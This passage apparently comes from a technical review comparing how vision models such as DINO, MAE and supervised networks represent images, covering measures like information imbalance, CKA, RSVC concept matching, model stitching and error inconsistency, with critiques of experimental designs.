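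Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared DINOv2 with a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt trained on labels, and with iGPT, which learns to predict an image's next pixel. They tested whether the models pass through the same intermediate steps. For example, two networks could both end up sorting objects by shape and colour, but one might separate the shapes first and the other the colours.

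Their measure, information imbalance, uses nearest neighbours. For each of N images, it finds the nearest neighbour in representation A and checks that neighbour's rank in representation B. The score is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × the average rank in B.

The score is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours are the same and close to 1 if they are unrelated. With 10,000 images and an average rank of 500, it is 0.1. It can differ between the two directions, which helps show whether one representation contains information that the other lacks.

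Layers at similar relative depths were usually the most alike, except in iGPT, whose layers all resembled one another. DINOv2's final layers were the hardest to predict from other models, with scores consistently above 0.4 (higher is worse). A late DINOv2 layer predicted the supervised vision transformer's layers with scores of 0.4 or lower, so DINOv2 seems to keep information that the supervised transformer discards.

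To find out what this information might be, Mahaut and Baroni sorted images by edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. For each property, they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which gave nine groups. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it. Random neighbours would do so 15.2% of the time.

In every model, more than 48% of neighbours in early layers shared a group. The share was much lower in the late layers of the two supervised models but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. DINOv2's late layers also grouped images that people had given similar names, while iGPT's did not. DINOv2 can therefore represent what an object is without discarding simple properties such as colour and texture.

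This fits the earlier point that DINO's objective doesn't encourage it to discard a lawn that appears in most crops of a photograph. But the models differ in size as well as objective. DINOv2 had about 1.1 billion weights, compared with 304 million for the supervised vision transformer, and its layers had more units. Mahaut and Baroni acknowledge that its larger size may have helped it keep more information. The result is also weak evidence about the original DINO, which is smaller and lacks the task with hidden patches.

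Mahaut and Baroni compared DINOv3 models with 22 million to 1.1 billion weights. Layers at similar relative depths were again the most alike, and model size had little effect on this. They also found that representations changed more smoothly from layer to layer in ConvNeXt networks trained with DINOv3's objective or with masked autoencoding than in large ConvNeXt networks trained on labels. The training method can therefore affect a network's intermediate processing as well as its final features, although the amount of training data also differed.

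### Features that appear under every objective

Two models can share many individual features even if their average similarity is low. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for units in different models whose activation maps correlate over the same images. It found such units across a set of models that included a supervised ResNet-50, DINO, MAE, CLIP and several image generators. Some features therefore appear whether a network learns from labels, captions, matching views of an image or missing pixels. But finding matching units doesn't show how much of each model they account for, or whether the unmatched units matter more.

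Shared dictionaries provide similar evidence about concepts. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary on DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images and their captions) and a supervised vision transformer. The shared concepts ranged from colours and textures to parts of objects. The dictionary wasn't trained on MAE, so it can't show which of these concepts also appear in a network that learns only by rebuilding pixels.

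### Does the pattern hold on other images?

Most of these comparisons used ImageNet photographs. Ciernik and colleagues tested 64 pre-trained models on 23 datasets, including ordinary photographs, flowers, aircraft, satellite images and medical scans. Thirty of the models were supervised, 20 were self-supervised and 14 were trained on images with text. The self-supervised group contained five DINO models, four DINOv2 models and three MAE models, as well as models trained with older methods to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect rotations.

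For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models on up to 10,000 images. They then took two datasets at a time and correlated the two lists of scores. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on ImageNet and 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2 on flowers. The correlation is 1 because the scores are in the same order and evenly spaced on both datasets, even though two of them are lower on flowers. A high correlation means that the pairs of models that are more similar on one dataset also tend to be more similar on the other, but all the pairs could still have low similarity.

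The average correlation over all pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The order of the model pairs therefore generally carries over fairly well from one dataset to another, but much better for some datasets than for others. Results on aircraft photographs and two kinds of medical image matched those on few other datasets.

The training objective had the strongest effect on these correlations. They were highest among self-supervised models and lowest for pairs that combined a supervised model with an image-text model. Model size had a smaller effect, and architecture mattered little. Ciernik and colleagues checked this with six reference models (a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each type of training) and found the same pattern.

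Their preferred explanation is that labels and captions tie features to particular categories, so the features carry over less well to images without those categories. They also mention that self-supervised tasks vary widely, which could raise the correlations by spreading out the CKA scores. Random changes of 0.05 between datasets barely affect the order of scores that range from 0.1 to 0.9, but can scramble the order if all the scores lie between 0.6 and 0.7. Comparing groups with an equal spread of scores would separate the two explanations.

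The result suggests that if DINO and MAE features differ greatly on ImageNet, they are likely to differ by a relatively large amount on other datasets too. But image-text models, whatever their architecture or training data, were more similar to each other than self-supervised models were, so learning without labels is not enough to make models learn the same features.

### A test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

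In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable models are converging on one representation of the world. It predicts that better models become more alike even if their objectives and training data differ, so DINO, MAE and supervised models should learn more similar features as they improve.

Ciernik and colleagues tested whether models that both perform well have similar features, as they should if good performance requires one particular representation. They trained linear classifiers on each model's features, then compared the difference in accuracy between every two models with the models' CKA.

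The link between accuracy and similarity depended on the dataset. On datasets with one kind of subject, such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no two accurate models were dissimilar. The link was weakest on ImageNet, out of 23 datasets, and many pairs of accurate models there were dissimilar. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied objects and backgrounds provide many different clues, so networks can do well with different features, while fewer features help to tell similar flowers apart.

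The accurate but dissimilar pairs are more informative than the correlations, because two poor models can also have similar accuracy. These pairs show that high accuracy on ImageNet doesn't require one shared representation, at least as CKA measures it. They don't rule out the weaker claim that models are slowly becoming more alike. In the reanalysis mentioned earlier, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared when measured with CKA but remained when measured with nearest neighbours.

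To test the weaker claim, researchers would need to track each training method separately as its models grow and improve. Ciernik and colleagues included MAE models in three sizes and DINOv2 models in four, but they analysed convergence across all their models together. It therefore remains unclear whether larger MAE and DINOv2 models are more alike than smaller ones.

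## Which change matters most when they are tested side by side?

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared the effects of changing the seed, the training images and the pre-training of one kind of bird classifier. A new seed changed the classifier's concepts least, and ImageNet pre-training changed them most. They scored each change with RSVC, which tests how well one network's activations predict another's concepts. But they trained only one or two networks per condition, and in other studies, new images changed a network's features about as much as new initial weights did.

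### Four changes to one bird classifier

The base network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on NABirds, identified the bird correctly in 34% of test photographs. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared its last layer before the output with the same layer in four other ResNet-18s.

Networks trained on the same photographs with different seeds learned highly similar concepts. The results of Mehrer and colleagues might suggest less agreement, because their networks from different seeds disagreed most about images of the same category, and RSVC examines one class at a time. But RSVC compares patches, and two networks can easily agree on the difference between a patch of sky and a patch of wing. Its regression also ignores how each network divides its features among its units.

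The next network was first trained without 169 classes of waterbird. Kondapaneni and colleagues then froze its other layers and trained a new classification layer on the full dataset so that it could classify those birds too. Its accuracy was 25%, nine percentage points below the base network's, but it had only slightly more dissimilar concepts than the network with a new seed. They call this result surprising.

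Perhaps a network can learn most of the features it needs for plumage and beaks from land birds alone, and many concepts each became slightly less precise. Ten concepts per class may also be too few to capture the fine details that separate similar species. Part of the accuracy gap could come from the procedure, since the base network's earlier layers had adapted to waterbirds and the second network's had not. The second network also trained on fewer photographs, and removing the same number at random would show how much of the gap is unrelated to waterbirds.

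Adding images had a larger effect. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a network on both NABirds and Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs labelled by make and model. This network reached 37% on the combined task, compared with 26% for the base network after they froze it and trained a new classification layer for birds and cars. This pair had many more dissimilar concepts in both directions.

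The base network predicted some of the second network's concepts poorly, which is easy to explain because it was not trained to learn what distinguishes a Mercedes. It is harder to explain why the second network also predicted some of the base network's concepts poorly, since both had trained on the same bird photographs. A ResNet-18 may have too few units to keep all its bird features while it learns about cars, which would fit Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training on one property can make others harder to decode. Repeating the experiment with wider networks would test this explanation.

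Of the four networks, the one that started from ImageNet weights and was then trained on NABirds had the most dissimilar concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that larger changes in training lead to more dissimilar concepts.

### Car models and car colours

To find out what the car photographs had changed, Kondapaneni and colleagues looked for concepts that one network used and the other lacked. They kept the concepts that changed the output most when replaced with the other network's predictions. From these, they took the 15 with the largest loss in correlation and picked the easiest to interpret.

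Two of the concepts that Kondapaneni and colleagues chose from the network trained on cars concerned particular kinds of car. One was a racing stripe found on the Shelby Mustang. The base network's activations sometimes did not separate the stripe from the colour blue, whatever the model of car. The other concept seemed to be a set of features common to Mercedes cars, though the researchers found the difference between the networks harder to interpret here.

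None of the base network's car concepts passed the same filter. Its dissimilar concepts came from bird classes and were mostly hard to interpret, such as one loosely related to sandy textures. When Kondapaneni and colleagues looked only at the effect on the output, they found two car concepts in the base network, for orange cars and yellow cars. The network trained on cars could reproduce these fairly closely, with small overestimates for other shades of orange, a different yellow and a particular style of car.

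RSVC extracts concepts from whatever photographs it is given, so it can find a "yellow car" concept in a network that has never trained on cars. This base network may be applying a feature for yellow that it learned from birds. The network trained on cars could represent both the colours and the models, while the base network had only the colours. This is a plausible account of what car labels add, but the examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such differences are. Kondapaneni and colleagues also say this account doesn't fully explain the networks' behaviour.

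### Why the four results are hard to rank

The test images changed along with the training. The comparison involving Stanford Cars included photographs of cars, while the others used only birds. Two networks trained on birds might also disagree more about cars than about birds, because neither had learned to handle cars. The dissimilar concepts from bird classes suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Scoring the pair on bird photographs alone would separate the effect of training from the effect of the test images.

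Accuracy also varied. A network with 25% accuracy may lack a concept simply because it has learned less overall. Kondapaneni and colleagues describe the concepts of networks with 34% accuracy as noisier and harder to interpret. Comparing networks at equal accuracy, for example by stopping the better one's training early, would help control for this.

Every comparison also used the same base network, so any unusual concepts in that network would count as dissimilar in all four comparisons. With only one pair per condition, we can't tell whether the slight increase after removing the waterbirds is larger than the normal variation between pairs of seeds.

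ImageNet pre-training also combines several changes. It adds more than a million photographs, a thousand other classes and longer training, and the network trains on the new images before the birds. The car experiment added far fewer images and mixed them with the birds. To test whether the starting weights matter on their own, researchers could train one network on cars first and birds second, and another on both together.

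### DINO and MAE with two fine-tuning seeds

Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared base-size vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet with DINO or MAE and fine-tuned on NABirds. Both reached 71.2%, so unequal accuracy can't explain the differences between them. The average similarities in the last layer were:

| Pair of fine-tuned models | Fine-tuning seeds | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
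| DINO and MAE | both the first seed | 0.80 |
| DINO and MAE | both the second seed | 0.80 |
| DINO and DINO | one of each | 0.89 |

These scores are correlations, so squaring them gives a rough estimate of how much of a concept's variation in one model is predictable from the other. That share is about 79% when the fine-tuning seed changes, as between the two DINO models, but only about 64% when the pre-training method changes, as between DINO and MAE.

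DINO and MAE were also the only pair of the four in the main experiments in which neither model had several important concepts that the other predicted poorly. They still differed on individual concepts. For example, one DINO concept isolated the blue jay's tail, but predictions of it from the MAE model were too low for tails and too high for apparently random patches.

The two DINO models started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in fine-tuning, so their score of 0.89 doesn't show how similar two separately pre-trained DINO models would be. If two such models scored 0.81 after fine-tuning, nearly all of the gap between 0.89 and 0.80 would come from the separate pre-training runs, and very little from the choice between DINO and MAE. Shared starting weights can matter a great deal, as they did for the first layers of the retinal networks that Raghu and colleagues trained.

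The experiment also has no pair of MAE models with different fine-tuning seeds. Fine-tuning might vary more from seed to seed for MAE, because information about object classes is initially less accessible in its final layer. If two such MAE models also scored only 0.80, much of the apparent difference between the methods could come from the fine-tuning seed.

### Which layers correspond

To compare the models across layers, Kondapaneni and colleagues used the faster correlation method and averaged the best matches over concepts and classes. In all four pairs of models in the main experiments, similarity was highest in the early layers, declined gradually with depth and rose slightly towards the end. The researchers suggest that the networks organise information more similarly as they approach a decision.

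The first three of the DINO model's 12 layers were very similar to the first eight of the MAE model's 12, but similarity fell considerably in DINO's later layers. The pattern was much the same with the second fine-tuning seed. Individual layers corresponded more closely between the two DINO models. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that a new seed changes individual concepts without changing the overall relationship between DINO and MAE.

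The paper suggests that DINO and MAE may diverge because of differences between supervised and self-supervised training. This explanation is odd because both models were pre-trained with self-supervision and then fine-tuned on the same labels.

This pattern is also the opposite of what Shekhar and colleagues found in models that had not been fine-tuned, where the first quarter of MAE's layers resembled the first half of DINO's. One possible reason is that RSVC uses only the class token. MAE pre-training sets no target for this token, so it may change slowly until late in the network even if the patch tokens change sooner. Fine-tuning could also have changed the pattern. Running RSVC on the patch tokens before and after fine-tuning would test both possibilities.

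### A different measure, a different order

In *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) found that changing the training images mattered about as much as changing the initial weights in most of the networks they tested. They trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-34 on CUB200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, after cropping each photograph to the bird.

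Their measure asks how much of one network's activations another network can reconstruct. Let x_A and x_B be the activations of networks A and B in the same layer. A small additional network g takes x_B and tries to produce x_A. It adds together a linear prediction and several predictions that pass through one or more ReLU steps. A penalty on the nonlinear predictions encourages g to use the linear one where it can. The instability is the share of variance that g fails to reconstruct,

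Var(x_A − g(x_B)) / Var(x_A).

The instability is 0 if B's activations determine A's perfectly and 1 if they don't help predict A's at all. Suppose A has a stripe unit with a variance of 3 and an independent wheel unit with a variance of 1, while B represents only stripes. Then g can reconstruct the stripe unit but not the wheel unit, so the instability is 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25.

To test initial weights, Liang and colleagues trained several networks of each design on the same photographs and averaged the instability over all pairs. To test training data, they split the photographs randomly in half and trained one network on each half. This gave the following results:

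| Layer | Different initial weights | Different halves of the data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional layer | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16, conv5-3 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 0.776 | 0.275 |

In AlexNet and VGG-16, the instability produced by changing the initial weights differed from that produced by changing the data by at most 0.04, and by no more than 0.003 in three of the four layers. In the ResNet-34 layer, changing the initial weights produced almost three times as much instability as changing the data. Between networks with different initial weights, the linear prediction alone accounted for only about 19% of the variance in this layer, compared with about 78% in VGG-16's conv5-3.

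Liang and colleagues attribute the high figure to overfitting. Deeper networks can represent more complex patterns but need more images to learn them reliably, so with a small dataset each initialisation may lead to different features. In another of their experiments, ResNet-34 networks trained from scratch on these birds did reach only about 31%, compared with 43% for VGG-16. But overfitting should be worse with half the photographs, and the networks trained on separate halves were much more alike than those trained on the full set. Overfitting could therefore explain why ResNet-34 is less stable than VGG-16, but not why 0.776 is so much higher than 0.275.

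The starting weights of the networks trained on separate halves of the data might explain the ResNet-34 result, but the paper doesn't specify whether the two networks in each pair started from the same weights. A shared start could have kept the ResNet-34 pair similar. Otherwise, that pair differed in both its images and its initial weights and still came out more alike, which would be strange. The comparison also used only one pair per design, so 0.275 could be an unusual result. The ResNet-34 row is too uncertain to show that initial weights generally matter more than data.

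The measure is also more permissive than RSVC because g can use nonlinear steps to recover features that a linear regression would miss. But its target is every unit's activations, while RSVC's is only ten concepts per class.

### Does the order hold?

"Seed, then data, then pre-training" is a fair summary of the ResNet-18 series, but the effect of data depends on how the data change. Mehrer and colleagues trained additional networks on entirely separate images of the same CIFAR-10 categories and found that consistency fell about as much as it did with new initial weights. Liang and colleagues' results for AlexNet and VGG-16 agree with this, as does the CIFAR-100 experiment by Li, Vu and colleagues, where using separate images lowered CKA much less than training randomness did.

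Training data therefore shouldn't have a single rank, because its effect depends on what changes. A new sample of the same kind of image ranks near the bottom, alongside the seed. New classes or a new kind of subject can have a larger effect, as Stanford Cars did. New labels can have an even larger effect, as when one network learned shapes and another learned digits from the same images.

The evidence that pre-training matters most is weaker. It comes mainly from one ResNet-18, and the x-ray experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues don't show the same pattern. In those experiments, even two networks trained from scratch had CKA scores close to zero, so pre-training could hardly lower them further.

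The order is for features, and a ranking based on the errors that networks make may differ. The best-supported claim about features is that a new seed changes concepts less than a large change in subject, task or pre-training does. Pre-training may change them more or less than new data does, depending on the particular pre-training and data.

### What a balanced experiment would need

Comparing more published models won't be enough to rank the changes, because the models' properties tend to vary together. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledged that objective, training data, architecture and size are often correlated across the models they compared, so a difference between two groups of models may have several causes.

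Summers and Dinneen used a better design. They varied sources of randomness one at a time and also several together, training 700 networks in total. In each condition, they took 25 networks and used CKA to compare every pair at six layers. The scores depended little on the source of randomness and much more on the layer. A similar design could also vary the images, the starting weights and the pre-training method.

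*Self-Supervised Pretraining Improves Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2021) used a smaller design. It trained five pairs of models that differed in both seed and initial pre-training (supervised or self-supervised) and five pairs that differed only in seed, and compared the two sets of similarity scores with a t-test. Five pairs per condition are enough to estimate how much the scores normally vary, which is impossible with a single pair. But if all the self-supervised models started from the same weights, the test still could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of that particular pre-training run.

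To separate these for DINO and MAE, researchers could pre-train four models with each method and fine-tune each one with two seeds. The resulting 16 models form 120 pairs:

- 8 pairs share their pre-trained weights and differ only in the fine-tuning seed,
- 48 pairs share a method but come from separate pre-training runs,
- 64 pairs differ in method.

Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the method, and comparing the first two would show the effect of repeating the pre-training. The 64 pairs are not independent results, because they all come from the same eight pre-training runs. One way to allow for this is to split the eight runs into two sets of four in every possible way and check how often the sets differ as much as DINO and MAE do. There are 35 such splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. With three runs per method there are only 10 splits,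 so even a perfect separation between DINO and MAE would give a p-value of 0.1.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the eight pre-training runs, which is probably why researchers usually reuse published weights. A version of the experiment with small networks and a smaller pre-training dataset would need much less compute. It could also include the data changes while keeping the number of training images and the test photographs constant.

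## Do differences in features change what the models predict?

Two networks can have many different features and still reach the same accuracy, although they rarely make all the same mistakes. A difference in one feature changes a network's output only if the network relies on that feature.

### Running one network on another's features

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's features. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) connect the first layers of one trained network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver, through a small stitching layer. They train only the stitching layer, to classify the training images. This layer computes each of the receiver's units as a weighted sum of the sender's activations at the same position in a ResNet's feature map, or for the same patch in a vision transformer.

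The stitching penalty is the stitched network's test error minus the receiver's own. If the receiver gets 5% of images wrong and the stitched network 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. Reordering or mixing units doesn't raise the penalty, because the stitching layer can undo it. Extra features that the receiver doesn't use don't raise it either. For example, adding 1,000 units with random activations to a layer would lower its CKA with another network, but the stitching layer can give those units zero weight.

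Bansal and colleagues first stitched together CIFAR-10 networks trained with different seeds. They tested ResNet-18 in three widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, even though CKA between networks with different seeds can be close to 0. Stitching networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

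They then stitched ResNet-50 networks trained with DINO, SimCLR and SwAV, three self-supervised methods that match views of an image, to a supervised ResNet-50. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, and the penalty was at most about 5 points. In a smaller version on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the penalty was at most 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. They did not test MAE.

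To test the effect of the number of training images, Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the 10,000-image network as the receiver. It was more accurate with the first layers of the 25,000-image network than with its own. The first few layers worked about equally well whichever network they came from, but in the middle of the network, layers trained on fewer images performed much worse. This suggests that networks can learn early features from few images. In a follow-up experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of an ordinary network's.

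Labels also mattered mainly in later layers. A ten-class network worked as well with the first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects as it did with its own first half. The same was true when the first half came from a network trained with half the labels randomised, but not when all of them were randomised.

Bansal and colleagues interpret these results as support for an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The name refers to Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike.

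### Can a stitch succeed when the features differ?

When a stitching layer is trained on labels, it only has to make the receiver give the right answers, not reproduce the receiver's usual activations. Suppose the receiver has a stripe unit and a wheel unit, and labels an image "car" if the wheel unit is above 0.5. Its activations, written as (stripe, wheel), are (1, 0) for a zebra, (0, 1) for a plain car and (1, 1) for a striped racing car. The sender has a single unit u, which is 0 for a zebra and 1 for any car, so its output is the same for both cars. A stitching layer that turns u into (0, 10u) makes the receiver label all three images correctly, but the activations it produces for a car, (0, 10), are unlike any the receiver normally computes.

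Real networks show similar behaviour. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) found that a late layer of one small ResNet can be stitched to a much earlier position in another with high accuracy. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. Even random noise worked if it fell into clusters. If each cluster corresponds to a class, a linear layer can translate the clusters into activations that the receiver classifies correctly, even though the noise contains no visual features.

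*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that such failures occur because stitching doesn't test which changes to an image each model ignores. For example, one bird classifier might rely on plumage and another on the water in the background. If the two cues always occur together in the images, a stitch between the classifiers can succeed, but swapping the backgrounds would expose the difference.

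*Model Alignment Search* (2025) shows that the stitching layer can also use directions in the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour. A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that the two networks solve the task in the same way.

Bansal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a control with an untrained network as the sender and found a high penalty, especially at later layers, so the stitching layer can't solve the task without useful input. But this control doesn't rule out a sender whose features are useful but different, as in the example with cars.

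Direct matching is a stricter control. It ignores the labels and chooses the stitching layer T that minimises ‖T(x) − y‖, where x and y are the sender's and receiver's activations for the same images. In the example, the best T gives (1, 0) for the zebra and (0.5, 1) for both cars. The receiver still classifies every image correctly, but the stripe unit is off by 0.5 for each car. The remaining distance reveals a missing feature that accuracy alone would not show. Direct matching also has an exact least-squares solution, which avoids the random variation that Klabunde and colleagues note in training the stitching layer.

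Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two approaches on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. They first stitched layers within a single network, where every layer should match itself best. They then looked for each layer's counterpart in another network of the same design. The percentages show how often each method picked the right layer:

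| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Label-trained stitching was hardly better than chance at finding a transformer layer's counterpart. Guessing among the 12 transformer blocks would be right 8% of the time.

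To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors could distinguish activations produced by label-trained stitching from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was accurate. The activations produced by direct matching looked normal when it gave high accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues' low penalties therefore show only that one network's layers contain enough information for another to do the task, not that the features are the same. A better test would be to repeat their comparison of supervised and self-supervised networks with direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity applied only to supervised networks. A failed stitch is more informative, and Balogh and Jelasity still accept failed label-trained stitching as evidence that two networks are *not* functionally similar,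 because the method has so much freedom to succeed.

### Replacing one concept at a time

Stitching replaces a whole layer, so it can't show which features affect the output. For this, Kondapaneni and colleagues added a replacement test to RSVC. It starts from the first model's concept coefficients U and concept directions W, and has four steps:

1. Copy the first model's U and replace one concept's column with the second model's predictions.
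2. Multiply the result by W to get a new set of activations.
3. Feed these activations to the first model's final layer and record its outputs.
4. Repeat this with predictions from the first model's own activations, and compare the two sets of outputs.

Without the last step, errors in the regression would look like differences between the models.

Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced each concept in the first model with the second model's prediction of it, then measured how far the activations moved, how much the output scores changed, and how often the predicted class stayed the same. The activations moved further when the second model predicted the concept less well, but the output scores changed only if the concept was also important to the first model.

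The earlier example of concept importance shows why. Suppose the output is 2u₁ + 0.5u₂ and a patch has coefficients u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = 0.8, which gives an output of 1. If the second model's prediction for the first concept is 0.2 too low, the output falls to 0.6. The same error in the second concept lowers the output only to 0.9.

One concept that did matter came from a small vision transformer's strawberry class and responds to mixed fruit that includes strawberries. A ResNet-50 could not reproduce it, and replacing it clearly changed the transformer's outputs. But Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that most of the difference in behaviour comes from many concepts of medium similarity and medium importance acting together, rather than from cases like this one. Replacing several concepts at once would check this directly, but the test replaces only one at a time.

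Unexpectedly, the concepts of the DINO and MAE bird classifiers lost less correlation than those of the other three pairs of models, but the activations, outputs and predictions changed by a comparable amount. These two models therefore seem more sensitive to small changes in a concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the dataset or the pre-training, because the other pairs classified ImageNet photographs and this pair classified birds. The dataset is a plausible cause, since similar species may differ only in small details, so a slight error in one concept could change the prediction. Repeating the test on DINO and MAE models fine-tuned on ImageNet would separate the two explanations.

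The replacement test also shows only what would happen to the first model if it had to rely on the second model's version of a concept. The second model may reach the same answer through other features. For example, the ResNet-50 can recognise strawberries without a concept for mixed fruit. Researchers have to compare the two models' predictions to find out whether they give different answers.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

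*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2022) compared the predictions of 82 models using error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. For example, if one model is right on images 1, 2 and 3 out of four and the other on images 2, 3 and 4, both have an accuracy of 75%, but their error inconsistency is 50%.

In their main comparison, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used models with about 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results. They compared each model with the same supervised ResNet-50. They also combined each pair by adjusting the models' confidence to match their accuracy and then averaging their outputs.

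| What differs from the base ResNet-50 | Models | Error inconsistency | Accuracy of the combined pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Hyperparameters, such as learning rate or dropout | 26 | 8.5% to 11.3% | 76.7% to 77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3% to 14.7% | 77.5% to 79.7% |
| Training framework, such as SimCLR | 2 | 12.5% to 12.8% | 77.9% to 78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5% to 23.0% | 79.7% to 83.4% |

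When two ResNet-50s differ only in their initial weights, one is right and the other wrong on one image in twelve. Combining them adds only about one percentage point of accuracy. The largest gain, almost seven points, came from a combination that included ALIGN, a model trained on images and their captions.

Even ALIGN shares many of its mistakes with the ResNet-50. If two models with accuracies of 76.2% and 75.5% made their errors independently, exactly one would be right on about 37% of the images (0.762 × 0.245 + 0.755 × 0.238). The actual figure was 23%. For the pair with different initial weights, it was less than a quarter of the 36% expected if their errors were independent.

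The categories' ranges overlap, so their order is less clear than it looks from the averages. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet had an error inconsistency of 14.7%, compared with 12.5% for a smaller one that also trained on a much larger labelled dataset. The models with the highest values, ALIGN and CLIP, differ from the base model in objective and architecture as well as in data. The framework category contains only two models and includes neither DINO nor MAE, so it can't show how much choosing between DINO and MAE affects predictions.

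Part of ALIGN's difference also comes from how it chooses a class. In the main comparison, it picked the class whose written name best matched the image, without training on ImageNet labels. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ALIGN's features instead, its error inconsistency with the ResNet-50 fell from 23.0% to 16.8%. Some of this drop is expected because ALIGN's accuracy rose to 84.7%, but error inconsistency also fell from about 63% to 53% of the level expected if the two models made errors independently.

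More direct evidence that features contribute comes from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on a mixture of final-layer features, some from the ResNet-50 and some from another model. It was more accurate than a classifier trained on either model's complete set, even though the mixture had no more features. Each model had therefore learned useful features that the other lacked. The gain was largest when the other model was CLIP. When they kept only the most varied features from both models, they needed 512 to reach 76% accuracy with models trained on different datasets, but 2,304 with models that differed only in their initial weights.

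The models also specialised by subject, with CLIP doing better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. Two ResNet-50s with different initial weights did not specialise in this way.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with six other models and found that CKA between the final features did not correlate well with how often the models' errors agreed. Six pairs are too few to estimate the strength of the relationship, but the result fits the earlier evidence that CKA is largely insensitive to fainter features, which can still determine what a model predicts for difficult images.

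### Same accuracy after a different training history

The models in that comparison differed in many ways at once. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) compared pairs of networks that differed only in the order of their training data. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other trained on the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

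Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this criterion within 10,000 training updates. To compare their features, Mutlu used a representation-history score,

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2,

where CKA₁ compares the second convolutional layer and CKA₂ the fully connected layer after it. The score is 0 if both layers arrange the images identically. In the matched pairs it averaged 0.139, which corresponds to an average CKA of 0.861, and the two networks gave different answers for 3.06% of the digits.

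The difference remained after more training, with an average score of 0.190 in five pairs that continued to 50,000 updates. The average was similar (0.162) in five matched pairs that trained on upright and rotated versions of all ten digits in opposite orders, so the effect doesn't depend on learning different classes first.

A disagreement of about 3% is large for networks this accurate. After 10,000 updates, the average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so they could disagree on at most 2.92% of the images, and they disagreed on 2.74%. If Mutlu measured error and disagreement on the same images, the two networks shared almost none of their errors.

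The networks still contained nearly the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the fully connected layer, and their average accuracies differed by 0.09 points with 500 labelled examples per digit and by 0.58 points with 50. The order of training therefore seems to have affected how the networks arranged the information more than what information they learned.

This is a single-author preprint about small networks and MNIST, one of the easiest image datasets, so its numbers may not apply to larger models. It also has no baseline for the seed, so some of the 0.139 may come from the fact that training tends to amplify small differences, even in a single initial weight. A comparison with pairs that saw the digit groups in the same order, but with the images shuffled differently within each group, would show how much of the 0.139 is due to the order of the groups.

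### Which inferences are safe?

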